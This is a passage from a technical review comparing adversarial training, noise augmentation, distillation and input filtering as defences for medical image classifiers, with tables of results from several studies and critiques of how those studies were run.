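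The last three methods measure similarity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the three predictions, computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each one from that average, and takes the mean. For example, if a network gives the correct label a probability of 90% for an original scan, 80% for a copy with altered contrast and 40% for an attacked copy, the average is 70% and the divergence is 0.11. With equal weight on both terms, RobustAugMix adds this divergence to the loss on the original scan (0.11), for a total of 0.22. RTDA adds it to the loss on the attacked copy (0.92), for a total of 1.03, and so penalises errors on the attacked copy much more heavily.

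On X-rays, adversarial training was the most accurate method under strong attacks, 3 to 5 points ahead of RTDA. It was also the most robust on ultrasound, where RTDA still scored above 70% at the largest attack budget tested and RobustAugMix fell to about 30%. AdvL and DataAug overfitted the ultrasound images, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left them out of those results. If they split the ultrasound data by frame rather than by video, nearly identical frames could be in both the training and test sets, which would make every method look better than it is.

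They chose the learning rate and other settings for ordinary training and kept them for all the other methods. This isolates the effect of the training method, but adversarial training might have done better with its own settings.

### The mammogram exception

For most attack budgets, adversarial training beat ordinary training on mammograms by no more than 5 points. RTDA was more accurate than every other method until its accuracy fell below 40%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack.

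A simpler explanation is that the training budget was tiny. If the budgets are L2 distances and pixels run from 0 to 1, spreading each budget evenly over the image gives these changes:

| Images | Size in pixels | Training budget | Change per pixel | In 8-bit grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 225 × 225 | 2 | 0.0089 | 2.3 |
| Ultrasound | 255 × 255 | 0.3 | 0.0012 | 0.3 |
| Mammograms | 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.00015 | 0.04 |

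A mammogram that differs from the original by 0.04 of a grey level is practically the same image, so adversarial training added little to ordinary training. The mammograms' high resolution also makes the undefended network look more robust than it is. Its accuracy stayed above 50% up to an attack budget of 5, but this is the same change per pixel as a budget of 1.1 on the smaller X-ray images.

RTDA and RobustAugMix differ only in whether the network learns its labels from the attacked image or the original. With a training budget of only 0.15, those two images are almost identical, so the methods should have produced similar networks, yet RTDA was clearly more robust. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues credit its use of attacked images for the labels, but this explanation would be more convincing if those images had differed more from the originals. Repeating the experiment with a larger training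 budget would show whether the advantage is real.

### Contrast changes

Adversarial training did not protect the networks against changes in contrast. On X-rays and ultrasound, the Brier scores of the adversarially trained networks were about as sensitive to these changes as those of ordinary networks. DataAug and AugMix worked best on X-rays, and DataAug worked best on mammograms, followed by RTDA. On ultrasound, where the test included both higher and lower contrast, AugMix and RobustAugMix did better than RTDA on the altered images but worse on the unaltered ones.

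The winning methods had trained on the same kind of contrast change used in the test, which gave them the same advantage that noise-trained networks have when the test noise matches the training noise. A scanner from another manufacturer might change contrast, sharpness and noise together, in ways the training images did not include. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of diagnostic AI in which fewer than 6% had validated their system on outside data, so few published results show how well classifiers perform when images differ in these ways.

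In earlier work on X-rays, RobustAugMix kept classifiers robust to common kinds of noise without lowering clean accuracy, but with some loss of accuracy under attack. RTDA was an attempt to recover the lost accuracy.

### Kidney and stomach cancer slides

In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested whether a change of network could replace adversarial training. They compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others. Both networks learned to recognise three types of kidney cancer from the microscope slides of 897 patients, and the test slides came from 249 patients in Aachen. The adversarially trained versions learned from PGD examples with a budget of 0.0015. The table gives the AUC:

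| Network and training | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 0.00025 | PGD, ε = 0.00075 | PGD, ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

After ordinary training, the transformer was much more robust than the ResNet, but an adversarially trained ResNet was more robust than either. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's AUC on unaltered slides by only 0.006. It helped the transformer only at the two larger attack budgets.

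Stomach cancer was harder. Adversarial training raised the ResNet's AUC at the largest budget from 0.000 to 0.595, only a little above chance, and lowered its AUC on unaltered slides from 0.782 to 0.754. The adversarially trained transformer had an AUC of 0.737 on unaltered slides and 0.657 at the largest budget.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried dual batch normalisation, which Han and colleagues had used to preserve clean accuracy. On kidney slides it gave an AUC of 0.946 without an attack, slightly below the 0.954 of plain adversarial training, and it offered no extra protection under attack.

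These budgets are very small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level in an 8-bit image. Saving the file would round this change away, so an attacker would have to alter the image after the software had loaded it. The undefended ResNet was fragile enough to collapse at this budget, but the defended version's 0.932 does not show that it would withstand an attack stored in an ordinary image file.

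### An attack that adversarial training did not stop

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran six attacks on 450 kidney tiles to test whether the protection extended beyond PGD. The table gives the share of tiles on which each attack succeeded. The first five attacks used a budget of 0.0015. AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a pattern, has its own scale, and the table gives its result at the strongest setting.

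| Attack | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, adversarial | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.0% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 3.6% |
| PGD | 50.2% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| FAB | 44.4% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Square | 24.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| AutoAttack | 48.7% | 6.9% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| AdvDrop | 55.8% | 75.8% | 45.1% | 64.4% |

Adversarial training with PGD also protected well against the other four attacks that add a small pattern. AutoAttack did barely more damage than PGD, and Square, which needs no gradients, did less. This is good evidence that the networks had become more robust and had not just masked their gradients.

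AdvDrop fooled both adversarially trained networks more often than the ordinary ones. At its weakest setting the difference nearly disappeared, with success rates of 68.9% against the adversarially trained ResNet and 68.7% against the ordinary one. Success rates did not rise steadily with attack strength, so the exact figures should be read with caution, but adversarial training did not help the ResNet at either setting. It also failed against PGD at a budget of 0.1, about 67 times the one used in training, where the attack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet on 72.4% of the tiles and the ordinary one on 64.0%.

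Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the coming attack, and they recommended transformers for pathology. However, their results for the first five attacks suggest that the type of pattern matters less than this conclusion implies. Adversarial training seems to require a good estimate of how large the change to the image will be and whether it will add a pattern or remove detail.

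The transformer was larger than the ResNet and had been pretrained on more photographs, but these differences alone probably don't explain why it was more robust. The researchers also tested BiT, a larger relative of the ResNet with more pretraining, and after ordinary training it was about as easy to fool as the ResNet. They found that the transformer had consistently smaller gradients, which means that its output changed less when the pixels changed.

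### Five versions of adversarial training

Dong and colleagues' benchmark compares versions of adversarial training. Besides PGD training and TRADES, it includes MART, which gives more weight to images the network misclassifies; HAT, which adds helper examples to protect clean accuracy; and MPAdvT, which another team designed for medical diagnosis. All the attacks have an L-infinity budget of up to 8/255, about 20 times the largest budget used to train the kidney networks.

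The table gives accuracy on the four grades of diabetic eye disease under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | 18-layer ResNet | Wide ResNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 28.3% | 41.5% | 24.2% |
| TRADES | 12.5% | 42.8% | 25.0% |
| MART | 36.7% | 40.3% | 26.8% |
| MPAdvT | 29.8% | 43.7% | 27.0% |
| HAT | 1.7% | 43.9% | 27.5% |

HAT came last of the five methods on the 18-layer network and first on the other two. MART came last on the wide network. Dong and colleagues conclude that PGD training and MART are more robust than TRADES and HAT, but this holds only for the 18-layer network. On the wide network, the five methods lie within 4 points of one another. These differences could be due to chance, because the test set has only 240 photographs and each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. All five methods beat ordinary training,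 and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method.

High accuracy under attack can also come from a network that has learned very little. On the two-class version of the task, MART scored 55.0% on unaltered photographs and 49.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best result of the five on that network. Giving every photograph the more common label would score at least 50% with or without the attack. PGD training looks less robust, at 42.1% under the same attack, but it was slightly better at the diagnosis, with 58.8% on unaltered photographs.

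The results are more useful at smaller budgets. At 1/255, PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.8% to 57.5% on the two-class retinal task, and from 8.5% to 47.9% on three classes of skin lesion. On chest X-rays with 14 possible diseases, it raised the AUC under PGD at the same budget from 0.233 to 0.671, compared with 0.714 on unaltered images.

Attacks computed on a different network did little harm to a PGD-trained network but still defeated an undefended one. Dong and colleagues computed PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 on a MobileNetV2 and tested ordinary and PGD-trained versions of the 18-layer network on them. On the two-class retinal task, the attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 71.3% to 10.4%, but the PGD-trained network's only from 58.8% to 55.8%. If a hospital keeps its network's weights secret, adversarial training would therefore protect the network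 better than it did in the white-box tests.

In the benchmark, adversarial training worked best on segmentation, where a network outlines a structure instead of classifying a disease. With ordinary training, an attack at 8/255 on chest X-rays reduced the overlap between the predicted and correct lung outlines from 0.988 to 0.246. With PGD training, the overlap fell only from 0.981 to 0.860. Lungs are large and have sharp edges, so small pixel changes probably obscure them less than they obscure a few tiny lesions in a retinal photograph.

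The benchmark also includes networks that learn from X-rays together with written reports. Dong and colleagues adapted them by adversarial training on one hospital collection and tested them on three others. Under PGD, the best version had an AUC of 0.694 on CheXpert, down from 0.866 without an attack. On PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, many of them rare, its AUC under PGD was 0.505, no better than chance. Dong and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that robustness carries over to new collections, but the results support this for CheXpert and not for PadChest.

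### Large or small networks

Dong and colleagues found that larger networks gained more from adversarial training. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, found the opposite on two of three medical tasks. The tasks used chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the layers of the retina. The budgets are on a different scale from the fractions above, and the attack in the last column is PGD.

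| Task and attack budget | Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Under attack, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 10 | ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-ray, 10 | ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 89.9% | 61.1% |
| Skin, 1 | ResNet-8 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 82.4% |
| Skin, 1 | ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 89.6% | 74.9% |
| OCT, 4 | ResNet-8 | 95.5% | 78.1% | 47.3% |
| OCT, 4 | ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 88.7% | 68.0% |

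The 8-layer network was more robust on X-rays and skin images, and the 50-layer network on OCT. On X-rays and OCT, the more robust network also kept more of its clean accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a network has to be large enough to learn the task under attack, and that extra size beyond this point can make training less reliable. The OCT results were erratic. A 32-layer network's accuracy on unaltered scans fell from 95.1% to 62.8%, a worse result than for either the smaller or the larger network. Losses of that size contradict any general claim that adversarial training reduces medical classifiers' clean accuracy only slightly.

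Rodriguez and colleagues found a much stronger effect of size among networks without a defence. With a budget of 1 on chest X-rays, a plain five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy under PGD, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.8%. Both had classified about 96% to 97% of unaltered images correctly. They therefore advise anyone who lacks the resources for a defence to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. Following this advice takes no extra effort, and the gap on X-rays is larger than the improvement most defences achieve. However, they tested these networks only with FGSM and PGD, and a gap this large should also be checked with an attack that needs no gradients.

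Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) made a similar comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, using AutoAttack, which Mouton and colleagues also used in 2026. They trained five networks on skin images, using ordinary or PGD training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, kept an accuracy of about 74% under attack. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, both designed to be small enough for phones, were very hard to defend. Together with Dong and colleagues' results for MobileNetV2, this suggests that networks built for speed are poorly suited to adversarial training, even though small networks did well in Rodriguez and colleagues' tests. ResNet-8, the small network in those tests, has few layers, while MobileNetV2 has many layers with few weights in each.

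### Robustness learned from photographs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and many medical image datasets are small. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by starting with five networks that other teams had already made robust on ImageNet photographs. They trained only the last layer of each network to detect fractures in X-rays, without computing any attacks during this training.

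Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, the five robust networks kept accuracies of 69.4% to 87.0%, while an ordinary network fell from 93.5% to 0%. The robust networks were also more accurate on unaltered X-rays, at 97.6% to 99.2%. However, the networks differed in design as well as in training, so the ordinary network may simply have been weaker, and the comparison does not show that robustness improved diagnosis.

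The result is encouraging for hospitals with few images, since features that are stable in photographs of animals and cars seem to remain stable in X-rays. But a fracture is a fairly conspicuous edge, and the same features may be too coarse for faint lesions. Najafi and colleagues used only PGD attacks and did not compare the frozen networks with one trained adversarially on the X-rays.

### Distillation

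Distillation trains a student network on the probabilities that a trained teacher network gives for each image. Probabilities such as 80% for one disease and 15% for another contain more information than a single label and discourage overconfident predictions.

Yenumala, Zhang and Lo, in *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, compared distillation with adversarial training. The teacher was a DenseNet-121, and the student was a smaller network they designed themselves. They used 28×28-pixel images from the public MedMNIST collections and attacked them with FGSM. The attack budget was 0.001 in adversarial training and ranged from 0.001 to 0.005 in the tests.

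| Training | Skin, clean | Skin, FGSM 0.005 | Retinal OCT, clean | Retinal OCT, FGSM 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% | 51.1% | 77.8% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial | 72.9% | 63.4% | 75.3% | 58.1% |
| Distillation | 69.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% | 77.1% |

There are several reasons to doubt distillation's large apparent advantage. The strongest test attack had five times the budget used for adversarial training, so the adversarially trained model was tested on much larger changes than it had learned from. About two-thirds of the images in the skin collection show ordinary moles, so a program that labelled every image a mole would score about 67% with or without an attack. The student's scores of 69.0% and 68.7% are close to that.

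The attack may also have been too weak. Yenumala and colleagues do not make clear whether they computed new adversarial examples for each defended network or reused those made for the original. Another of their results suggests reuse. On breast ultrasound, an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 scored 71.8% on unaltered images and 74.4% under the strongest attack. An attack computed from a network's own gradients should rarely raise its accuracy, although label leaking could also explain the increase. If the student was tested on images computed for the teacher, its accuracy is evidence of resistance to a transferred attack, but only weak evidence of resistance to a white-box one.

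In 2016, Carlini and Wagner had already tested a closely related distillation defence on digits and small photographs, and their attack fooled the distilled networks every time. Dong and colleagues describe another medical study, on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, that favours distillation over adversarial training, but its comparison also relied on FGSM. These results give little reason to prefer distillation until someone tests the distilled medical networks with PGD or AutoAttack attacks computed afresh for those networks.

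The experiment illustrates one practical drawback of adversarial training, the computing power it requires. Yenumala and colleagues used an ordinary computer without a powerful graphics card and could not complete adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on the largest collection, which has 109,309 scans.

### Blurring and compressing the input

Some defences clean the image before classification without changing the network. Pal and colleagues compared two of these, Gaussian smoothing and JPEG compression, with adversarial training on chest X-rays. Gaussian smoothing, which is not a form of Gaussian augmentation, blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. JPEG compression discards fine detail. For adversarial training, they used altered images for half or three-quarters of the training samples. The table gives the AUC for several diseases; without an attack, the undefended network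 scored 0.799. The last column gives results for their own attack, which uses an image generator.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, half | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, three-quarters | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

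Adversarial training did best against all four attacks, but even its best AUC, 0.599, is too low for clinical use. This is partly because the attacks were strong. The FGSM images had a structural similarity of only 0.516 to the originals, and the noise was plainly visible. In the experiment with several diseases, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 73.8% of the images made by the image generator. In the other 26.2%, the attack had apparently changed what the X-ray showed, so no defence should be expected to recover the original label.

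Such filters also pass tests easily if the attacker doesn't account for them. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, broke five published medical defences of various kinds by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Which defences each study compared

Two studies come close to testing Gaussian augmentation against computed attacks. Li and Liu trained on Gaussian noise and attacked with FGSM, but did not try adversarial training. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) tests a method that adds randomness to the input and the network's internal signals, and compares it with six other defences under PGD and AutoAttack. The method differs from training an ordinary network on noisy copies, and randomness inside a network can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are.

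Vatian and colleagues' study is the only one in the table below that includes both adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation, and the only one that includes bounded ReLU. It is also the only one whose test did not use a computed attack.

| Study | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation | Bounded ReLU | Other options compared | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | None (random noise) |
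| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Dual batch normalisation, transformer | PGD, AutoAttack and four others |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Network size | FGSM, PGD |
| Li and Liu | – | Yes | – | – | FGSM |
| Dong and colleagues | Five versions | – | – | Network size | PGD, AutoAttack and others |
| Yenumala and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Distillation | FGSM |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Contrast changes, AugMix, combined methods | PGD |
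| Najafi and colleagues | On photographs only | – | – | – | PGD |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Network design | AutoAttack |
| Pal and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Gaussian smoothing, JPEG compression | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, image generator |

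## Why adversarial training tends to come out ahead

No medical study has compared all three defences under a strong computed attack, so the case for adversarial training rests partly on reasons to expect it to work better. Three explanations have some supporting evidence. First, attacks find the most damaging image changes, which random noise almost never produces. Second, errors on noisy and attacked images often come from the same decision boundary, so moving that boundary away from the images reduces both. Third, adversarial training makes a network stop using faint patterns that a small change can reverse. Most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs, but the evidence on faint patterns comes from medical images.

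### Noise rarely points in the harmful direction

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, suppose a network's score for the correct label is a weighted sum of n pixels. If every weight has size a, an attack that changes each pixel by ε lowers the score by ε × n × a, while noise with standard deviation σ shifts it by only about σ × √n × a.

If ε and σ are equal, the attack has √n times the effect of typical noise. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that is 224 times the effect. Noise would lower the score as much as the attack only if its effect were 224 standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 10,900. In practice, noise training never includes the kind of image that an attacker would use.

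An attack changes the network's score much more than Gaussian noise does, even though noise training normally uses a sigma much larger than the attack's budget. With a sigma of 0.05 and an ε of 0.005, the attack's effect is 22 times as large. If the weights are 0.01 and the score is 2, the network gives the correct label a probability of 88%. The attack lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the loss by 0.85, while the noise raises the average loss by only 0.0007. To match the attack's effect on the score, sigma would have to be 1.12, more than the full range from black to white.

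The ratio of 224 assumes that every pixel matters equally. If only 100 pixels affect the score, the ratio is √100, or 10. The argument is therefore weaker for a network whose score depends mainly on the few pixels of a small lesion.

In experiments by Preble and colleagues, adding noise to a layer inside a network helped even when the noise did not imitate an attack. They shaped some of the noise to match the layer's response to attacked images and some to match its response to images with Gaussian noise. The two gave similar protection against white-box attacks, although the Gaussian version did slightly worse against weak ones. Noise based on other image changes, such as blur, protected less.

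This result may fit the direction argument better than it first seems. The early layers of a network amplify some changes more than others, so even random noise in the image is probably more concentrated in the directions the network is sensitive to by the time it reaches later layers. Ordinary Gaussian augmentation adds noise only to the pixels, where it has no preferred direction.

The direction argument explains why noise training gives limited protection against attacks, but not why adversarial training sometimes does better even on random noise, where noise training should have the advantage.

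### One boundary, two kinds of error

Ford and colleagues tested whether training against Gaussian noise also protects against adversarial changes, and vice versa. They compared three networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 photographs: one with ordinary training, one trained on Gaussian noise with a sigma of up to 0.4, and the PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released. For each test image, they measured the sigma at which each network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, and the L2 distance to the nearest error that PGD could find.

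On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise the network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

When the decision boundary is flat, its distance from the images and the classifier's accuracy on noisy images have to increase together. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, so it can reduce errors on noisy images without using any in training. This may be why it did so well in the 2019 test, which added only random noise to CT and MRI scans.

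The link is looser for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away from the photograph, and Ford and colleagues found one at 0.189. But they also found an error with a different label, "indri" (a kind of lemur), only 0.024 away. An attacker can exploit such an error even if noise seldom produces it.

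Noise training tends to leave rare errors in place. After training with a sigma of 0.1, one network still mislabelled at least one noisy copy in 1,000 for about 40% of the test images. By the same formula, those images have an error within a distance of about 0.31, equivalent to changing each colour value by 1.4 brightness levels out of 255. Errors this rare add almost nothing to the average loss, so more training on noise hardly affects them, whereas PGD searches for them directly.

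Ford and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy for some of these corruptions. The last two columns are for networks trained on noise with sigma up to 0.1 and up to 0.4.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian, 0.1 | Gaussian, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
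| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| All 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |

Noise training beat adversarial training on all three kinds of noise in the table. Shot noise is the most relevant to CT because it follows a Poisson distribution, as X-ray photon counts do. Adversarial training did better on all five kinds of blur. On Gaussian blur, it scored 82.1%, compared with 74.2% for the weaker noise training and 75.3% for ordinary training.

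Adversarial training and noise training both greatly reduced accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the one trained with the weaker noise 19.4%. This may be because both methods teach a network to ignore faint differences, and low contrast makes every difference faint. The loss of accuracy is a serious drawback for scans, whose contrast varies with the machine and its settings.

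### Random noise in *PRBench*

Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench* is the largest direct comparison of noise training and adversarial training. It covers 229 networks of ten designs, trained on seven datasets of digits and photographs, none of them medical. The researchers tested the networks with attacks and with 100 randomly noised copies of each test image.

The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet on three image collections. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-50 contains 50 classes of photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness under uniform noise that changes each value by up to 0.03 or 0.12.

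| Images | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| | Gaussian | 93.3% | – | 99.4% | 85.3% |
| | PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| | TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| CINIC-10 | Ordinary | 86.9% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 1.3% |
| | Gaussian | 84.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| | PGD | 68.3% | 35.1% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
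| | TRADES | 69.2% | 34.3% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-50 | Ordinary | 79.9% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| | Gaussian | 79.1% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 91.0% |
| | PGD | 63.3% | 31.8% | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| | TRADES | 66.0% | 28.9% | 99.2% | 89.8% |

Gaussian training gave no protection against AutoAttack on the two collections with reported results. Against random noise, PGD training did best or nearly best throughout, and its lead over Gaussian training grew as the noise got stronger. From results like these, Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness to random noise comes "for free" with adversarial training. They call this a deliberately bold hypothesis and add that it does not make methods aimed at random noise obsolete.

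Two features of the design favour adversarial training. Most importantly, the noise scores count only images that a network labels correctly without noise, so PGD training is not penalised for mislabelling 10 to 16 points more of the clean images than Gaussian training does. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a network labels correctly in noise:

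| Images | Noise limit | Gaussian | PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 92.8% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 79.6% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.03 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.12 | 44.0% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-50 | 0.03 | 78.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet-50 | 0.12 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.2% |

By this count, Gaussian training is clearly better in weak noise, and adversarial training is better by a wide margin only on CINIC-10 in strong noise. A hospital would care about this count, since a wrong diagnosis matters whether or not noise caused it. The type of noise also matters. With Gaussian test noise on CIFAR-10 and the limit still 0.12, the figures were 65.8% for Gaussian training and 76.7% for PGD.

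The comparison also favoured adversarial training because Zhang and colleagues kept the training noise within the attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, so the noise-trained networks were tested on noise up to four times stronger than any they had trained on. Stronger training noise would probably have helped them at 0.12 but somewhat reduced their accuracy on clean images.

The ImageNet-50 results may be the most useful guide to scans, because the images are closer to scans in size. Even the ordinary network kept 87.5% of its correct labels in the strongest noise, compared with 47.1% on CIFAR-10. Larger images give a network more neighbouring pixels to average the noise over, which leaves less room for any defence to help. Gaussian training also slightly beat TRADES at all four noise limits tested, and its accuracy on clean images was 13 points higher.

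Some of the lost clean accuracy is avoidable. KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training, finds the change to an image that shifts the network's prediction the most, as TRADES does, but then trains on the altered image with its correct label, as PGD training does. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 44.8% under AutoAttack. With uniform noise of up to 0.12 added, it labelled about 83% of all images correctly, more than networks given either Gaussian or PGD training.

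Training with Gaussian noise took 3 seconds for each pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, the same as ordinary training, while PGD training took 30. Gaussian training also carried over better to new images. With noise of up to 0.03, the gap in probabilistic robustness between training and test images was 5.7 points for Gaussian training and 11.4 for PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate on training images than on test images.

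Zhang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical bound. The most harmful alteration to an image can shift abruptly when the model's weights change, which makes the training loss less smooth and adds a term to the bound that grows with the attack budget. Another term shrinks as the number of training images rises, so the gap could be a particular concern for small medical collections.

### Features that a small change can reverse

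Scans and slides contain patterns that help with classification but that people do not notice. Mouton and colleagues call a pattern, or feature, robust if it still indicates the same class after the most harmful change within the perturbation budget, and non-robust if it then indicates a different one.

Suppose one type of tissue has a faint chequerboard texture, with alternate pixels 0.01 brighter and 0.01 darker than average. A network can detect it by adding up the pixels that should be brighter and subtracting those that should be darker. In a 32-by-32 image, the texture contributes 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.2 to the total. Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.05 is five times stronger than the texture at each pixel, but shifts the total by about 0.05 × 32 = 1.6, so the network can still detect the texture. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 4/255 can shift the total by 16, to −5.8, which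 indicates the reverse texture.

Training on noise therefore does little to discourage the network from using the texture, whereas adversarial training penalises it for doing so. This would also explain why Gaussian training in *PRBench* kept most of the clean accuracy but gave no protection against strong attacks.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether such features exist in medical images. They used five MedMNIST collections, covering bowel tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal OCT scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound. For each collection, the experiment had four steps:

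1. Train a network on the original images and labels.
2. Take every training image that it labels correctly, pick a class at random, and use 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the network choose that class.
3. Give each altered image the randomly chosen class as its new label, and train a second network on these images alone.
4. Test the second network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

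To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels. A slide that shows muscle might be labelled "tumour". The visible features no longer match the labels, but the non-robust features do, because the attack has changed them. If the second network does better than chance on real images, it must have learned from the non-robust features.

It did so on all five collections. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% on bowel tissue (PathMNIST), where random guessing would score 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia (PneumoniaMNIST), where guessing would score 50%. The separation may not be perfect, since an attack could also slightly strengthen some visible features of the new class. But changes of at most four grey levels would not make muscle look like a tumour, so the results are good evidence that medical images contain useful non-robust features.

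The same study measured what happens when a network relies less on them. Mouton and colleagues trained further networks with TRADES and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget:

| Collection | Clean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
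| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The ordinary networks scored almost zero under AutoAttack. On unaltered images they were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones, with 88.6% against 76.1% on bowel tissue and 82.9% against 72.6% on OCT. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further.

On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, the order reversed. Adversarial training raised average balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on bowel tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OCT. On chest X-rays, however, the adversarially trained network did not do best. The network that had learned only from non-robust features also did well on the corrupted X-rays, which suggests that features an attacker can easily reverse may still survive ordinary changes in image quality.

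These results support the features explanation more directly than the earlier comparisons do, but they do not show that adversarial training is better than noise training at removing non-robust features, because Mouton and colleagues did not train a network on Gaussian noise. They also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show many of the details a radiologist would use, and artificial corruptions instead of scans from other hospitals. Even the improved accuracy of 45.8% on bowel tissue is too low for clinical use.

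### Why a cap on activations adds little

Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both give the network new images to learn from, while bounded ReLU leaves the images, labels and loss function unchanged. If no activation in a batch exceeds the cut-off t, a capped network has the same outputs and gradients as an uncapped one with the same weights, so training updates both in the same way. If some activations exceed t, their gradients become zero, and the network gets less information from those images.

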